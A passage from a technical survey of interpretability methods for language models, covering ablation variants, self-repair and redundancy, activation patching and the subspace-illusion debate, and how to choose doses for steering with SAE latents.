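A dose of 1 leaves the score unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 gives the component its score from the other prompt. Suppose the component in the worked example scores 2.6 on the true statement and 1.4 on the false one. Replacing either score with their mean, 2, is then a dose of 0. Zero ablation is a dose of −3.3 for the true statement, which moves its score far past that of the false one. For the false statement it is a dose of +3.3, which exaggerates the signal the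 researcher meant to remove. In real data, the midpoint differs from pair to pair, so mean ablation is a dose of 0 only on average.

The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes matters little. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares the two on large sets of model parts over six tasks and finds that the resulting drops in accuracy are highly correlated. For sets chosen by one attribution method, the average necessity score is 0.56 under zero ablation and 0.59 under mean ablation, and for sets chosen by another it is 0.11 and 0.14. However, these sets contain a tenth of the model's parts, and zero and mean ablation should differ most for a single direction with a large and steady score.

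### Optimal ablation

Suppose a component's score is always 1 or −1, equally often, and the later layers use only its absolute value. The output is then normally 1, whichever value the score takes. Zero and mean ablation both set the score to 0, and the output falls to 0. This makes the component look essential, but the whole effect comes from giving the later layers a value they never normally receive.

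Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways for an ablation to do harm. *Deletion* removes information about the input that the later layers needed. *Spoofing* inserts misleading information, so that the later layers treat the input as a different one, or receive a combination that never came up in training. (Damage from such unnatural states is a problem for other interventions as well.) Li and Janson want to measure deletion alone, and so they choose the constant that does the least harm:

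$$r^* = \arg\min_r \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, \mathcal{L}\big(F(h - (s - r)u),\, F(h)\big) \right]$$

Here F is the rest of the model, and the loss 𝓛 measures how far the ablated output is from the original. In the absolute-value example, r* is 1 or −1 and the loss is zero.

No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower expected loss than the optimal constant. A random replacement, as in resample ablation, has an expected loss equal to the average over the constants it might draw, and an average can't be lower than the minimum. Mean ablation and optimal ablation both remove all information about the input from the component, so any extra loss from mean ablation is due to spoofing. With a linear readout and a squared loss, the optimal constant is the mean score, so the two methods differ only when the later layers are nonlinear or the loss has another form.

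In GPT-2 small, optimal ablation gives a much lower loss than the other methods. Li and Janson ablated each attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention block) and each MLP block on the task with the two names. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 33% of the loss under mean ablation, 18% of the loss under resample ablation, and 11% of the loss under zero ablation. They also compared the methods with counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with other names to keep it consistent with the rest of the input. The ranking of components under optimal ablation correlated at 0.91 with the counterfactual ranking, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

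There is no formula for the optimal constant, so researchers have to search for it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, starts at the mean and runs up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent for each component, stopping early if the loss on held-out prompts no longer improves. This takes much more computation than finding a mean. The method can also underestimate a component's importance on a narrow task. If every prompt has the same right answer, the best constant may promote that answer, and the component will look unimportant even if the model needs it to find the answer.

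### Self-repair

When a researcher ablates a component, the later layers run on the edited activation, so their outputs change too. Sometimes these changes partly compensate for the missing component, and the ablation then understates what the component contributes in the unedited model.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They compared two measures of a layer's importance, both based on the logit of the model's top answer. A logit is the raw number that the model turns into a probability. The *direct effect* is what the layer's output adds to that logit without passing through any later layer. They could compute it from the layer's output and the model's final matrix because the residual stream is a sum. The *total effect* is the change in the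 logit when they ablated the layer and let all the later layers respond. They used resample ablation, with replacements from 15 other prompts.

The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts, even though ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. To find out why, the researchers measured the direct effect of every later layer before and after each ablation. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18 and the contribution of attention layer 20 rose. Many late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less once the attention layer no longer raised it.

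In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a layer that directly adds 1 to the logit would therefore lower it by only about 0.3. That drop is still visible, but the effect of a component with a smaller contribution could easily fall below a researcher's threshold. At layer 23 of 32, a linear function of the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. Earlier researchers had suspected that models learn such backups from dropout, a training method that switches off random units. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

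Whole layers are much coarser than principal directions or latents. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, but it was partial and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens the later layers overcompensated, so removing a useful head improved the prediction.

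Part of the repair requires no response from any later attention or MLP block. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Ablation usually shortens the vector, so the division makes everything that remains larger. If S and S′ are the factors before and after ablation, and no other block responds,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

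where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in the length of the vector has hidden more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair.

Zero ablation removes a direction by setting the activation's raw projection onto it to zero, which shortens the activation unless that projection was already zero. In the worked example, the activation's length falls from 3.16 to 1.8. If the next block divides by the length before applying the readout, the output falls from 1.11 to 0.5, or by 55%. Without the division, it would fall by 74%.

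Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was too noisy to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues, who work at the company Lexsi Labs, argue that it mostly has one. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they studied how the model judges whether a statement is true. One or two neurons in each model carried a little over half of the effect. The researchers varied the dose λ on these core neurons and measured how much each of 81 later directions then contributed to the verdict. Within the natural range of doses, the contribution followed a straight line:

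$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions and negative for 52, which are called *counterweights*. For example, a direction with own = 0.2 and γ = −0.5 contributes −0.3 in the normal run (λ = 1), so it works against the verdict. When the core neurons are ablated (λ = 0), it contributes +0.2. An experiment that compared only these two runs would make the direction seem to compensate for the ablation. On the linear account, the direction was already responding to the core neurons in the normal run, and ablating them only removed the negative part of its contribution.

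The researchers fitted the lines at three doses and then predicted the response at intermediate ones, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. This makes it less likely that a backup switches on at some threshold, although they note that another smooth curve might fit as well. It could also explain the noise, because a standard ablation gives every prompt a different dose. But they tested only one task, with a one-word answer, and chose the 81 directions because their weights promoted or suppressed words about truth and falsity. It is not yet known whether most self-repair works this way. Either way, a component can contribute substantially even if ablating it has a small total effect.

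A researcher can look for backups directly by ablating in two stages. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures the effect of ablating a candidate unit in the normal model and again after removing the main set of components, then takes the difference. Ablating a dormant backup has a small effect at first and a much larger one once the main components are gone. A unit whose ablation has the same effect in both conditions scores zero, however large that effect is.

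### Redundancy

Ablation can also miss a component even when no other component changes to compensate for its removal. If two components are active and either is enough to produce the answer, removing one leaves the answer unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024).

Dictionaries can create redundancy by splitting a concept across several latents. Suppose an SAE spreads "the text is in German" over five latents, and each adds 0.4 to the log-odds of a German reply. A researcher who ablates them one at a time and ignores effects below 0.5 will conclude that none of them matters, although together they add 2. If any one of the five is enough for the later layers, ablating a single latent will have no effect, and lowering the threshold won't help. Similarly, when a latent fires on several words, removing it at one token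 position may have no effect because attention blocks can fetch the information from the other positions.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examines neurons instead of latents, including a group of six associated with "an" before a vowel. The researchers ablated nearly all other MLP neurons in the same layers, then tested all 64 subsets of the group and measured how far the predictions moved from those of the normal model. Removing any one neuron left this distance between 0.06 and 0.07, so the group still worked when any one member was missing. In a second group, which copies text from earlier in the prompt, removing one particular neuron raised the distance from 0.05 to 7.37.

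Components can look more redundant than they are if researchers record only whether ablation changes the final answer. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images when the image conflicts with what the model has learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, the researchers ablated a group of 21 attention heads. For 85.5% of the answers that flipped, no single head's ablation was enough to cause the flip. In the smaller PaliGemma 3B, the share was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60% of the group's effect. Even where single ablations flipped no answers, they still reduced the logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7.

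Ablating redundant components together can reveal an effect that single ablations miss, but ablating a group can also hide effects that cancel out. If one component raises the output by 1 and another lowers it by 1, removing both changes nothing, although removing either one alone does. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) therefore counts a set of components as unimportant only if the output is preserved when any subset of them is removed. A researcher can test all 64 subsets of six neurons, but 40 latents have about a trillion subsets, so in practice the researcher has to test a sample of them, along with each latent alone and the full group.

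### Removing the same information at two sites

The transformers trained on nested brackets, where removing depth and distance had so little effect, show how much the site of an ablation can matter. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* uses models with two layers and one attention head per layer. The researchers found the directions for depth and distance with supervised probes trained on the true values, rather than with PCA or a dictionary, and removed them from the residual stream by zero ablation, using the formula for a subspace.

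For distance, the result depends on how many directions they removed. Taking out two directions did not change accuracy on distant bracket pairs, and taking out eight lowered it by 1.5 percentage points. With 16 of the 64 dimensions gone, it fell by 32 points on average, and with 32 gone, by 46. The near-zero effect therefore holds only for small subspaces. (Random subspaces of the same size did more damage throughout this range, so the larger drops are not good evidence that the model uses distance in particular.)

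The researchers also removed the probe directions inside the attention block. This block computes a query vector and a key vector from each activation, and the match between one position's query and another's key determines how much information flows between them. In the second layer, a closing bracket normally gives about 98% of its attention to its matching opening bracket. The researchers mapped the probe directions into the space of queries and keys, removed them there, and recomputed the attention. Removing eight directions reduced the attention to the matching bracket by 78 percentage points, and removing 32 reduced it by 89.

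Removing eight directions from the queries and keys had a large effect, while removing eight from the residual stream did little. The order of computation may explain the difference. The probes read the residual stream after the last layer. If the researchers removed the directions there too, the attention block had already found the correct bracket, and the rest of the model no longer needed depth or distance.

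One result is a loss of accuracy and the other a loss of attention, so their sizes can't be compared directly. Blocking the attention link entirely lowers accuracy by 97 points in harder versions of the task, so a large loss of attention probably lowers accuracy too, but that is an inference. The edits also remove different things. The matrix that produces queries can map other directions of the residual stream onto the same part of the query, so removing that part also removes their contribution. The experiment is good evidence that a null result at one site doesn't carry over to another, but weaker evidence that the attention block uses depth and distance specifically.

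An analysis of unsupervised components might have missed all of this. A probe restricted to the first ten principal directions explained 8% of the variance in depth, while a probe on the full activation explained 44%. Ablating those ten directions would therefore have been a poor test of whether the model uses depth.

### What a null result and a positive result license

If replacing a component's score with a constant hardly changes the output on any tested prompt, the model doesn't need the score to vary at that site. This conclusion holds only for those prompts and with the rest of the model running normally. The component's constant part may still matter under mean or optimal ablation, because these edits leave a constant in place.

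Before concluding from a null result that the model doesn't use the component at all, the researcher has to rule out other explanations. This requires removing related latents together, removing the component at every token position and at earlier sites, and checking whether its effect grows once likely backups are removed. Reporting the smallest effect the experiment could have detected also helps.

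If the output does change, it depends on the difference between the component's natural score and the chosen reference value. Under zero ablation, the change may be due entirely to removing a constant offset. Under mean ablation, it may come from giving the later layers a value they rarely or never receive. If the search for the best constant succeeded, a large loss under optimal ablation supports the stronger claim that no constant can replace the score. None of these results shows that the component's label is right or that the component matters more for this task than for others. Ablating a random direction might also do as much damage.

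*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traces how models represent whether something is alive. In each of four models, it found a set of connections sufficient for the task, removed that set, and ran the same search on what was left. The second search found almost nothing that could do the task. The paper concludes that there is no strong, compact backup that this procedure can find, but leaves open that a backup might be spread over many more connections or appear only with other data.

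## Patching: exchanging a component between two prompts

Patching replaces a component's score on one prompt with its score on another. If the component carries what distinguishes the two prompts, the output should move towards the second prompt's answer. This prediction is more specific than the one ablation tests, that the answer will get worse when the component loses its score, because an answer can get worse in many ways.

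### The procedure and the formulas

The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one property, such as "The Colosseum is in" (the base) and "The Eiffel Tower is in" (the source). They run the model on the source and record the component's score at one layer and token position. Then they run the model on the base, replace the score at the same place with the recorded one, and run the later layers on the edited activation. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component carries information about which landmark the prompt is about.

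For a unit direction u, with h_b and h_s the base and source activations, the edit is

$$h_b' = h_b + (u^\top h_s - u^\top h_b)\,u$$

This is the ablation formula with the source's score as the reference value. For several perpendicular directions, placed in the columns of a matrix U, it becomes

$$h_b' = h_b + U U^\top (h_s - h_b)$$

For an SAE latent, the edit adds (z_s − z_b) times the decoder direction. For a cluster, the closest equivalent is to add the source's centroid and subtract the base's.

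In the ablation example, the activation was (3, 1), the direction u was (0.6, 0.8), and the later layers added the first coordinate to half the second, giving an output of 3.5. Suppose the source activation is (1, 1), which gives an output of 1.5. The two activations' scores along u are 2.6 and 1.4, so the patch adds −1.2u to the original activation. The new activation is (2.28, 0.04) and the output is 2.3, a change of 1.2 out of the 2 units that separate the prompts' outputs. Patching the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) instead changes the output by the other 0.8.

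The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, with the differing words in the same places. Otherwise the researcher has to decide which positions in the two prompts correspond.

### The normalised effect

Raw changes in the output are hard to compare across prompts, so researchers usually divide by the difference between the two unedited runs:

$$R = \frac{M(\text{patched}) - M(\text{base})}{M(\text{source}) - M(\text{base})}$$

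M is often the difference between the logits of the two answers. R is 0 if the patch changes nothing, 1 if the output matches the source run, and 0.6 in the worked example. Patching the whole activation at every position of one layer always gives R = 1, because the later layers then receive the same input as in the source run. Patching a single component can give an R above 1 or below 0. If the two runs barely differ, R is unstable, and it is safer to divide the average change in M by the average difference in M between the runs.

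The formula does not work when both prompts have the same right answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) studies such a pair in GPT-2 Small, using the task with two names. The base is "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", and the source swaps the names in the first sentence. The answer is "Mary" in both. The model finds it using a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, which steers later attention heads away from that name. Patching only this signal from the source into the base should steer those heads away from "Mary" instead, so that the model answers "John".

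They therefore measure how much of the base's logit difference D, the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John", the patch removes:

$$\text{FLDD} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{base}}}$$

FLDD stands for fractional logit difference decrease. D is normally about 3.5, which corresponds to odds of 33 to 1. At an FLDD of 50% the log-odds have halved, at 100% the two names are equally likely, and above 100% the wrong name is more likely.

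Another common measure is *interchange accuracy*, the share of pairs on which the patched model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. It is easier to interpret than a change in logits, but it can miss partial effects. For example, a patch that halves the log-odds on every prompt may have an accuracy of zero.

### Which run receives the patch

Often one prompt is clean, meaning it contains the information the model needs, and the other is corrupted. Patching from the clean prompt into the corrupted one supports different claims than patching in the opposite direction.

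Patching a component from the clean prompt into the corrupted one, also called denoising, tests sufficiency in the weaker sense described earlier. If this restores the right answer, the component carries enough of the missing information for the rest of the model to produce that answer. The model may still have other ways to get the answer.

Noising, which patches the component's score from the corrupted prompt into the clean run, tests whether the model needs the clean score when everything else is intact. It is an ablation with the corrupted score as the reference value, so redundancy and self-repair can hide an effect here too. Patching in both directions can show whether either of two components is enough for the answer or both are needed, the two arrangements described earlier.

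Neither the Colosseum prompt nor the Eiffel Tower prompt is corrupted, and each patch removes one value and inserts another. If the logit of "Rome" falls, the base run depended on the original score, and if the logit of "Paris" rises, the new score carries information about the source. The logit difference combines these two changes, so it helps to report each logit separately.

### Matching components to a variable

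PCA and SAEs find components but don't identify which variable, if any, each one represents. *MIB* tests whether some set of them matches a variable in a hypothesis about how the model solves a task. The hypothesis is a small program with named variables, such as the carry in two-digit addition. In the base prompt "17+25=" the carry is 1, and in the source prompt "30+47=" it is 0. Setting the carry to 0 in the program changes the base prompt's answer from 42 to 32. If a set of components holds the carry, replacing their values in the base prompt with those from the source prompt should make the model answer 32, which is not the correct answer to either prompt. A patch that copies the source prompt's answer, 77, fails the test.

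To choose the set, the benchmark learns a binary mask:

$$h_b' = h_b + \sum_i m_i\,(s_i^{\text{source}} - s_i^{\text{base}})\,u_i, \qquad m_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here sᵢ is a component's score and uᵢ is the direction it writes. The mask is trained to make the model's output match the program's as often as possible, and interchange accuracy is then measured on test pairs. The benchmark applies the same procedure to principal components, SAE latents and the raw coordinates of the activation.

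Two other points of comparison are patching the whole activation and distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method that trains new directions so that patching them produces the predicted answers. DAS can learn any direction, while a mask can only select from a fixed list of components.

The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are the one with two names, two-digit addition, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, easy school science questions (ARC), and questions about cities (RAVEL). The benchmark uses only prompts that the model answers correctly without an intervention. For Llama-3.1 8B, the interchange accuracies in per cent, averaged over layers and with the best layer in brackets, are:

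| Variable | DAS | Raw coordinates | Principal components | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter (ARC) | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Position of the answer (ARC) | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Carry (addition) | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Continent (RAVEL) | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
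| Country (RAVEL) | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Language (RAVEL) | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

DAS has the highest average in every row. Neither principal components nor SAE latents consistently improve on raw coordinates of the residual stream, although there is no obvious reason to think those coordinates are meaningful units. Principal components come close to DAS on the science questions but fall behind on the cities.

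Patching the whole activation at the best layer transfers the answer letter correctly every time. The answer's position is harder to transfer. If the right choice is third in the source prompt, the patched model should give the letter of the third choice in the base prompt. But patching the whole activation often carries over the source's letter too, which is wrong when the two prompts label the third choice differently.

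SAE latents do poorly on this variable. Their best layer scores below the best layer for the whole activation on both multiple-choice tasks, in Gemma and in Llama. A mask that selected every latent would transfer the whole activation except for the SAE error term, so either the error term holds some of the information about position or training failed to find a good mask.

The RAVEL scores are less impressive than they look, because an intervention that did nothing would score about 50%. Half of the prompts are about an attribute other than the patched one, and on these the patch should not change the answer. For the country attribute, the averages of 48% for principal components and 50% for latents are no better than this baseline.

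The amount of data also matters. The questions about colours provide only about 100 examples. For the answer letter in Qwen-2.5, the mask over principal components averages 22%, compared with 46% for raw coordinates and 86% for DAS. The benchmark paper suggests that there were too few examples to estimate the principal directions well. The task with two names instead uses the squared error in predicting GPT-2's logit difference. Principal components and raw coordinates had almost the same error, at 2.24 and 2.22 for the position of the repeated name and 2.33 and 2.35 for its identity.

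A low score can also mean that the hypothesis is wrong. No method clearly finds the carry, and the results for Gemma are at chance. The models may not compute a carry, or they may represent it in a form that no set of directions captures. If DAS succeeds where principal components fail, the variable may be present but not isolated by the components. This conclusion assumes that DAS finds something the model already uses.

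### The subspace illusion

Makelov and colleagues show that patching a direction can change the answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction for the task. Their main case is the hidden activation of an MLP block. In GPT-2 Small this activation has 3,072 coordinates, and a matrix W_out maps them to the 768 numbers the block adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation therefore have no effect on anything later. A direction v₁ within these dimensions is *causally disconnected*, meaning that W_out v₁ = 0. A direction v₂ is *dormant* if changing its score would affect the output but its score is the same on both prompts.

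Suppose that the score on v₁ differs between the prompts by δ, and that v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. Combine them with equal weight:

$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_1 + v_2)$$

The score on v differs by δ/√2, because only v₁ contributes to the difference. Patching v adds

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = \frac{\delta}{2}\,(v_1 + v_2)$$

to the hidden activation. W_out discards the v₁ part, so the block's output changes by (δ/2) W_out v₂. Patching v₁ alone has no effect because the later layers ignore it, and patching v₂ alone has none because its score doesn't change. The combined direction takes its difference in score from v₁ and uses it to move the activation along v₂.

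Patching a direction can change a network's output through a coordinate that the network doesn't use on natural inputs. For example, a small network turns an input x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, so its output is x. The first coordinate doesn't affect the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it is zero on every natural input. Patching the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, as if the patch had transferred the input, but the change comes entirely from the dormant coordinate.

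In GPT-2 Small, the researchers used DAS to find one direction for the position of the repeated name in the layer-8 MLP, and another in the residual stream just after it. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction. Every part of the residual stream can affect some later layer, so there they removed the part that three name-copying attention heads don't use to compute where they attend. Each cell gives the FLDD, then the share of answers that flipped.

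| Patched at the last token | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream, after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7%, 4.2% | 140.7%, 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5%, 0.2% | 127.5%, 63.1% |
| Whole activation | −8%, 0.0% | 123.6%, 54.8% |

Patching along the MLP direction removes almost half of the log-odds in favor of the right name, but patching the entire MLP activation slightly increases them. Most of the direction's effect also depends on a part of it that cannot affect the output by itself. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect when the corresponding part is removed, and patching the whole residual-stream activation also works.

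Patching subspaces of 100 dimensions gave similar results, so the one-dimensional patch doesn't seem to have been too narrow for what the MLP represents. There was a direction with an even stronger effect when the MLP's weights were replaced with random matrices, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned.

They expect such directions in most MLP blocks between two parts of a model that communicate through the residual stream. The signal enters each of these blocks, so their hidden activations will usually differ between the prompts in some disconnected direction. W_out can also write almost any direction of the residual stream, including the one the later part reads.

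They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction could change the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "Rome", but patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect. They also showed that ROME, which edits a fact with a small change to W_out, is nearly equivalent to an intervention on one direction in layers 20 to 35. ROME's success at a layer is thus weak evidence that the model stores the fact there.

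### Whether this is an illusion

Patching the direction (v₁ − v₂)/√2 changes the block's output by −(δ/2) W_out v₂, which exactly cancels the effect of patching v. One could therefore say that the MLP contains two directions that carry the position signal, and that patching only one of them leaves its effect uncancelled. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it unlikely, because it would mean that nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of the model contains such a pair.

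Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). Natural activations vary in many directions that later weights ignore, so a direction that correctly describes this variation will often have a disconnected part. They argue that testing a direction by removing this part can therefore reject good directions. Their example is the third coordinate of the tiny network, which does carry the input. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector from x = 5 into x = 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

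This calculation is unfair to the direction because the patching formula needs a vector of length one, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. Rescaling it to length one gives the full 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss. The supposedly illusory direction also passes the rescaled test. When a network has one output, that output depends on only one direction, so the connected part of any other direction points along it. The example therefore can't show whether the test works in an MLP with 768 outputs. It is still true in general that a direction isn't wrong just because it has a disconnected part.

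Their second objection is that the effect in GPT-2 Small is too weak to need an explanation. The model gets 91.6% of answers right, and the patch flipped at most 4.2%. In their own work with DAS, they report accuracies of around 85%. They read the result as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of a model usually share a signal, and that three parts with effects of this size would be enough to flip the answer. The objection is also weaker for the experiments on facts, where the patches did change answers.

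The MLP direction counts as used under the definition given earlier, because changing its score changes the output. This classification is right for someone who wants to predict what an edit will do. But the direction's effect is little evidence of how the model normally finds the name, and the result for the whole MLP is better evidence of that. Anyone claiming that the model itself uses a component at some site should therefore also report the effect of patching the whole activation there.

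### How training objectives inflate the effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when a part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole. Let Δ = h_s − h_b, and let w be the gradient of the output halfway between the two activations. To first order, patching a unit direction d changes the output by

$$e(d) = (w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta)$$

For any complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to wᵀΔ, the effect of patching the whole activation. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole activation only if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign.

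If the activations on the two prompts differ by Δ = (1, 0) and the output is linear in the activation with weights w = (1, 1), patching the whole activation changes the output by 1. Patching only the direction halfway between Δ and w changes it by 1.21, and patching only the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.21. The case w = (0, 1) is an example of the subspace illusion. Patching the whole activation then has no effect, but patching the halfway direction changes the output by ½, and patching the perpendicular direction changes it by −½.

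For a single pair, the halfway direction always has the largest effect. If θ is the angle between w and Δ, and θ is below 90°, its effect divided by that of the whole is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

The same formula holds for averages when all pairs share one gradient direction. This is nearly true for the last layer's activation at the final token when every pair contrasts the same two answers. On such tasks, the median angle between the gradient and the average change was 79.7°. At that angle, patching the best direction has 3.3 times the effect of patching the whole activation.

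Whether a method finds such a direction depends on its training objective. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the predicted answer, so training favours larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared this with a squared error that is smallest when the patch has the same effect as switching the whole prompt. Patching the entire final activation has exactly that effect. Across fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, DAS with cross-entropy exceeded the whole-prompt effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and each model's median was between 1.64 and 3.00 times that effect. With the squared error, the median difference from the whole-prompt effect was 3%. The excess with cross-entropy persisted on new prompts, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain it.

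Earlier in the network, patching the trained direction usually had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at the same layer and position. The difference was significant at 16,489 of 18,221 sites in six models with up to a billion parameters. For example, when Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review, patching the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 moved the answer by 9% of the difference between the two prompts, while patching the trained direction moved it by 86%.

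Most of that effect came from attention. The patch made later heads attend more to the verb, and holding all later attention weights at their base values removed 89% of the effect. Over all sites, this removed 58% of the excess. The first-order formula doesn't predict these cases well, because attention can respond sharply to a large enough change.

An excess doesn't show that a direction is wrong. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has an FLDD of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole activation. Patching the whole activation is also an imperfect reference, because it can miss information that the model uses only in combination with other positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also patched each site together with one other region of the prompt, and the trained directions still exceeded this stronger reference at 15,998 sites.

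### Components fixed before the test

PCA, k-means and SAEs choose their components without using the output, so their training can't favour directions with inflated effects. Results from CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, are consistent with this. Tanyel and Ayvaz found an error in the benchmark's published code, but it doesn't affect ten of the tasks. On those ten, DAS had a larger effect than patching the whole activation in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods, which include PCA and k-means, did so in 76 of 600 cases.

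PCA rules out the subspace illusion when the dormant direction has the same score on every activation in the data. The dormant direction then has zero variance, so every principal direction with nonzero variance is perpendicular to it and cannot combine it with a disconnected direction. But a direction that is dormant on the task prompts may vary in ordinary text, and PCA fitted to ordinary text could then mix it with a disconnected one. SAEs offer no such guarantee, although a latent that moved activations in a direction where they never vary would usually raise the reconstruction error.

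Learning a mask over the components can still inflate the effect of patching. Suppose that five principal components have effects of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.2, and that nothing else differs between the prompts. Patching everything has an effect of 1.0. A mask trained for the largest effect reaches 1.5 by leaving out the two components with negative effects. A mask can't rotate directions as DAS can, so it has less room to inflate the effect. With hundreds of components and many small negative effects, the excess could still be large.

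A mask over SAE latents can move the activation further than patching all the latents would, because decoder directions can overlap. Suppose two latents write almost the same direction, and between the base and the source one score rises by 5 while the other falls by 4. The activation moves by only about 1 in that direction, but a mask that patches only the first latent moves it by 5. With perpendicular components, patching a subset never moves the activation further than patching all of them. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that the effects of a dictionary's parts need not add up to the effect of the whole. To first order, they do add up if the change in the SAE error term is included, but the separate effects can be large and have opposite signs.

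How much this affects *MIB* is uncertain. *MIB* trains its masks for agreement with a program, so a patch is rewarded for changing the answer when it should change and penalised for changing it when it should stay the same. This penalty limits inflation on tasks such as RAVEL. It also makes whole-activation patching a poor reference there, because patching everything about a city changes attributes that should stay the same. A mask may therefore beat the whole activation on RAVEL only because it separates one attribute from the others.

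The experiments on inflated effects used trained directions and subspaces, not masks over fixed components, so the size of the problem for masks is unknown. A researcher can check for it by also patching the components that the mask left out. If patching these moves the output away from the source's answer, part of the mask's effect comes from breaking up a cancellation present in the normal run. A researcher can also train the mask to match the effect of patching the whole activation, rather than to produce the most confident answer. With DAS, the same change of target brought the effects inside the network close to those of whole-activation patching.

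## Steering: adding a component

Ablation and patching replace a component's score with a value that the researcher chooses. Steering adds a fixed amount of the component's direction, whatever its score was before:

$$h' = h + \alpha u$$

Here u is the component's direction and α is the dose. Researchers usually make the same edit at every token position, both while the model processes the prompt and while it generates text, and then examine that text. In the worked example with h = (3, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), a dose of 2 moves the activation to (4.2, 2.6) and raises the output from 3.5 to 5.5. A dose of −2 lowers it to 1.5. The change in output is proportional to the dose because the readout in this example is linear, but a language model's response often isn't proportional.

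For an SAE latent, u is the decoder direction. For a principal direction, u and −u solve the same maximisation problem, so PCA doesn't determine the sign and the researcher has to try both. For clusters, the closest equivalent is to add a multiple of the difference between two centroids.

### Choosing the dose

Latents vary widely in their maximum scores, so researchers often set α to a multiple of the latent's maximum on a large body of text. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) use plus and minus twice that maximum in *Many Are My Names*, a study of how a model represents the speaker it is playing. The edit is added to the latent's existing contribution, so the positive edit triples that contribution on a prompt where the latent is already at its maximum.

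Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, instead scale the dose to the length of the activation. At the layers they steer, this length averages about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, where they test doses up to 1,000, and about 35 in Llama-3.1-8B, where they test doses up to 10. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set the latent's score to a fixed value between 100 and 575. This is the ablation formula with a very high reference value, so it adds less on tokens where the latent is already active.

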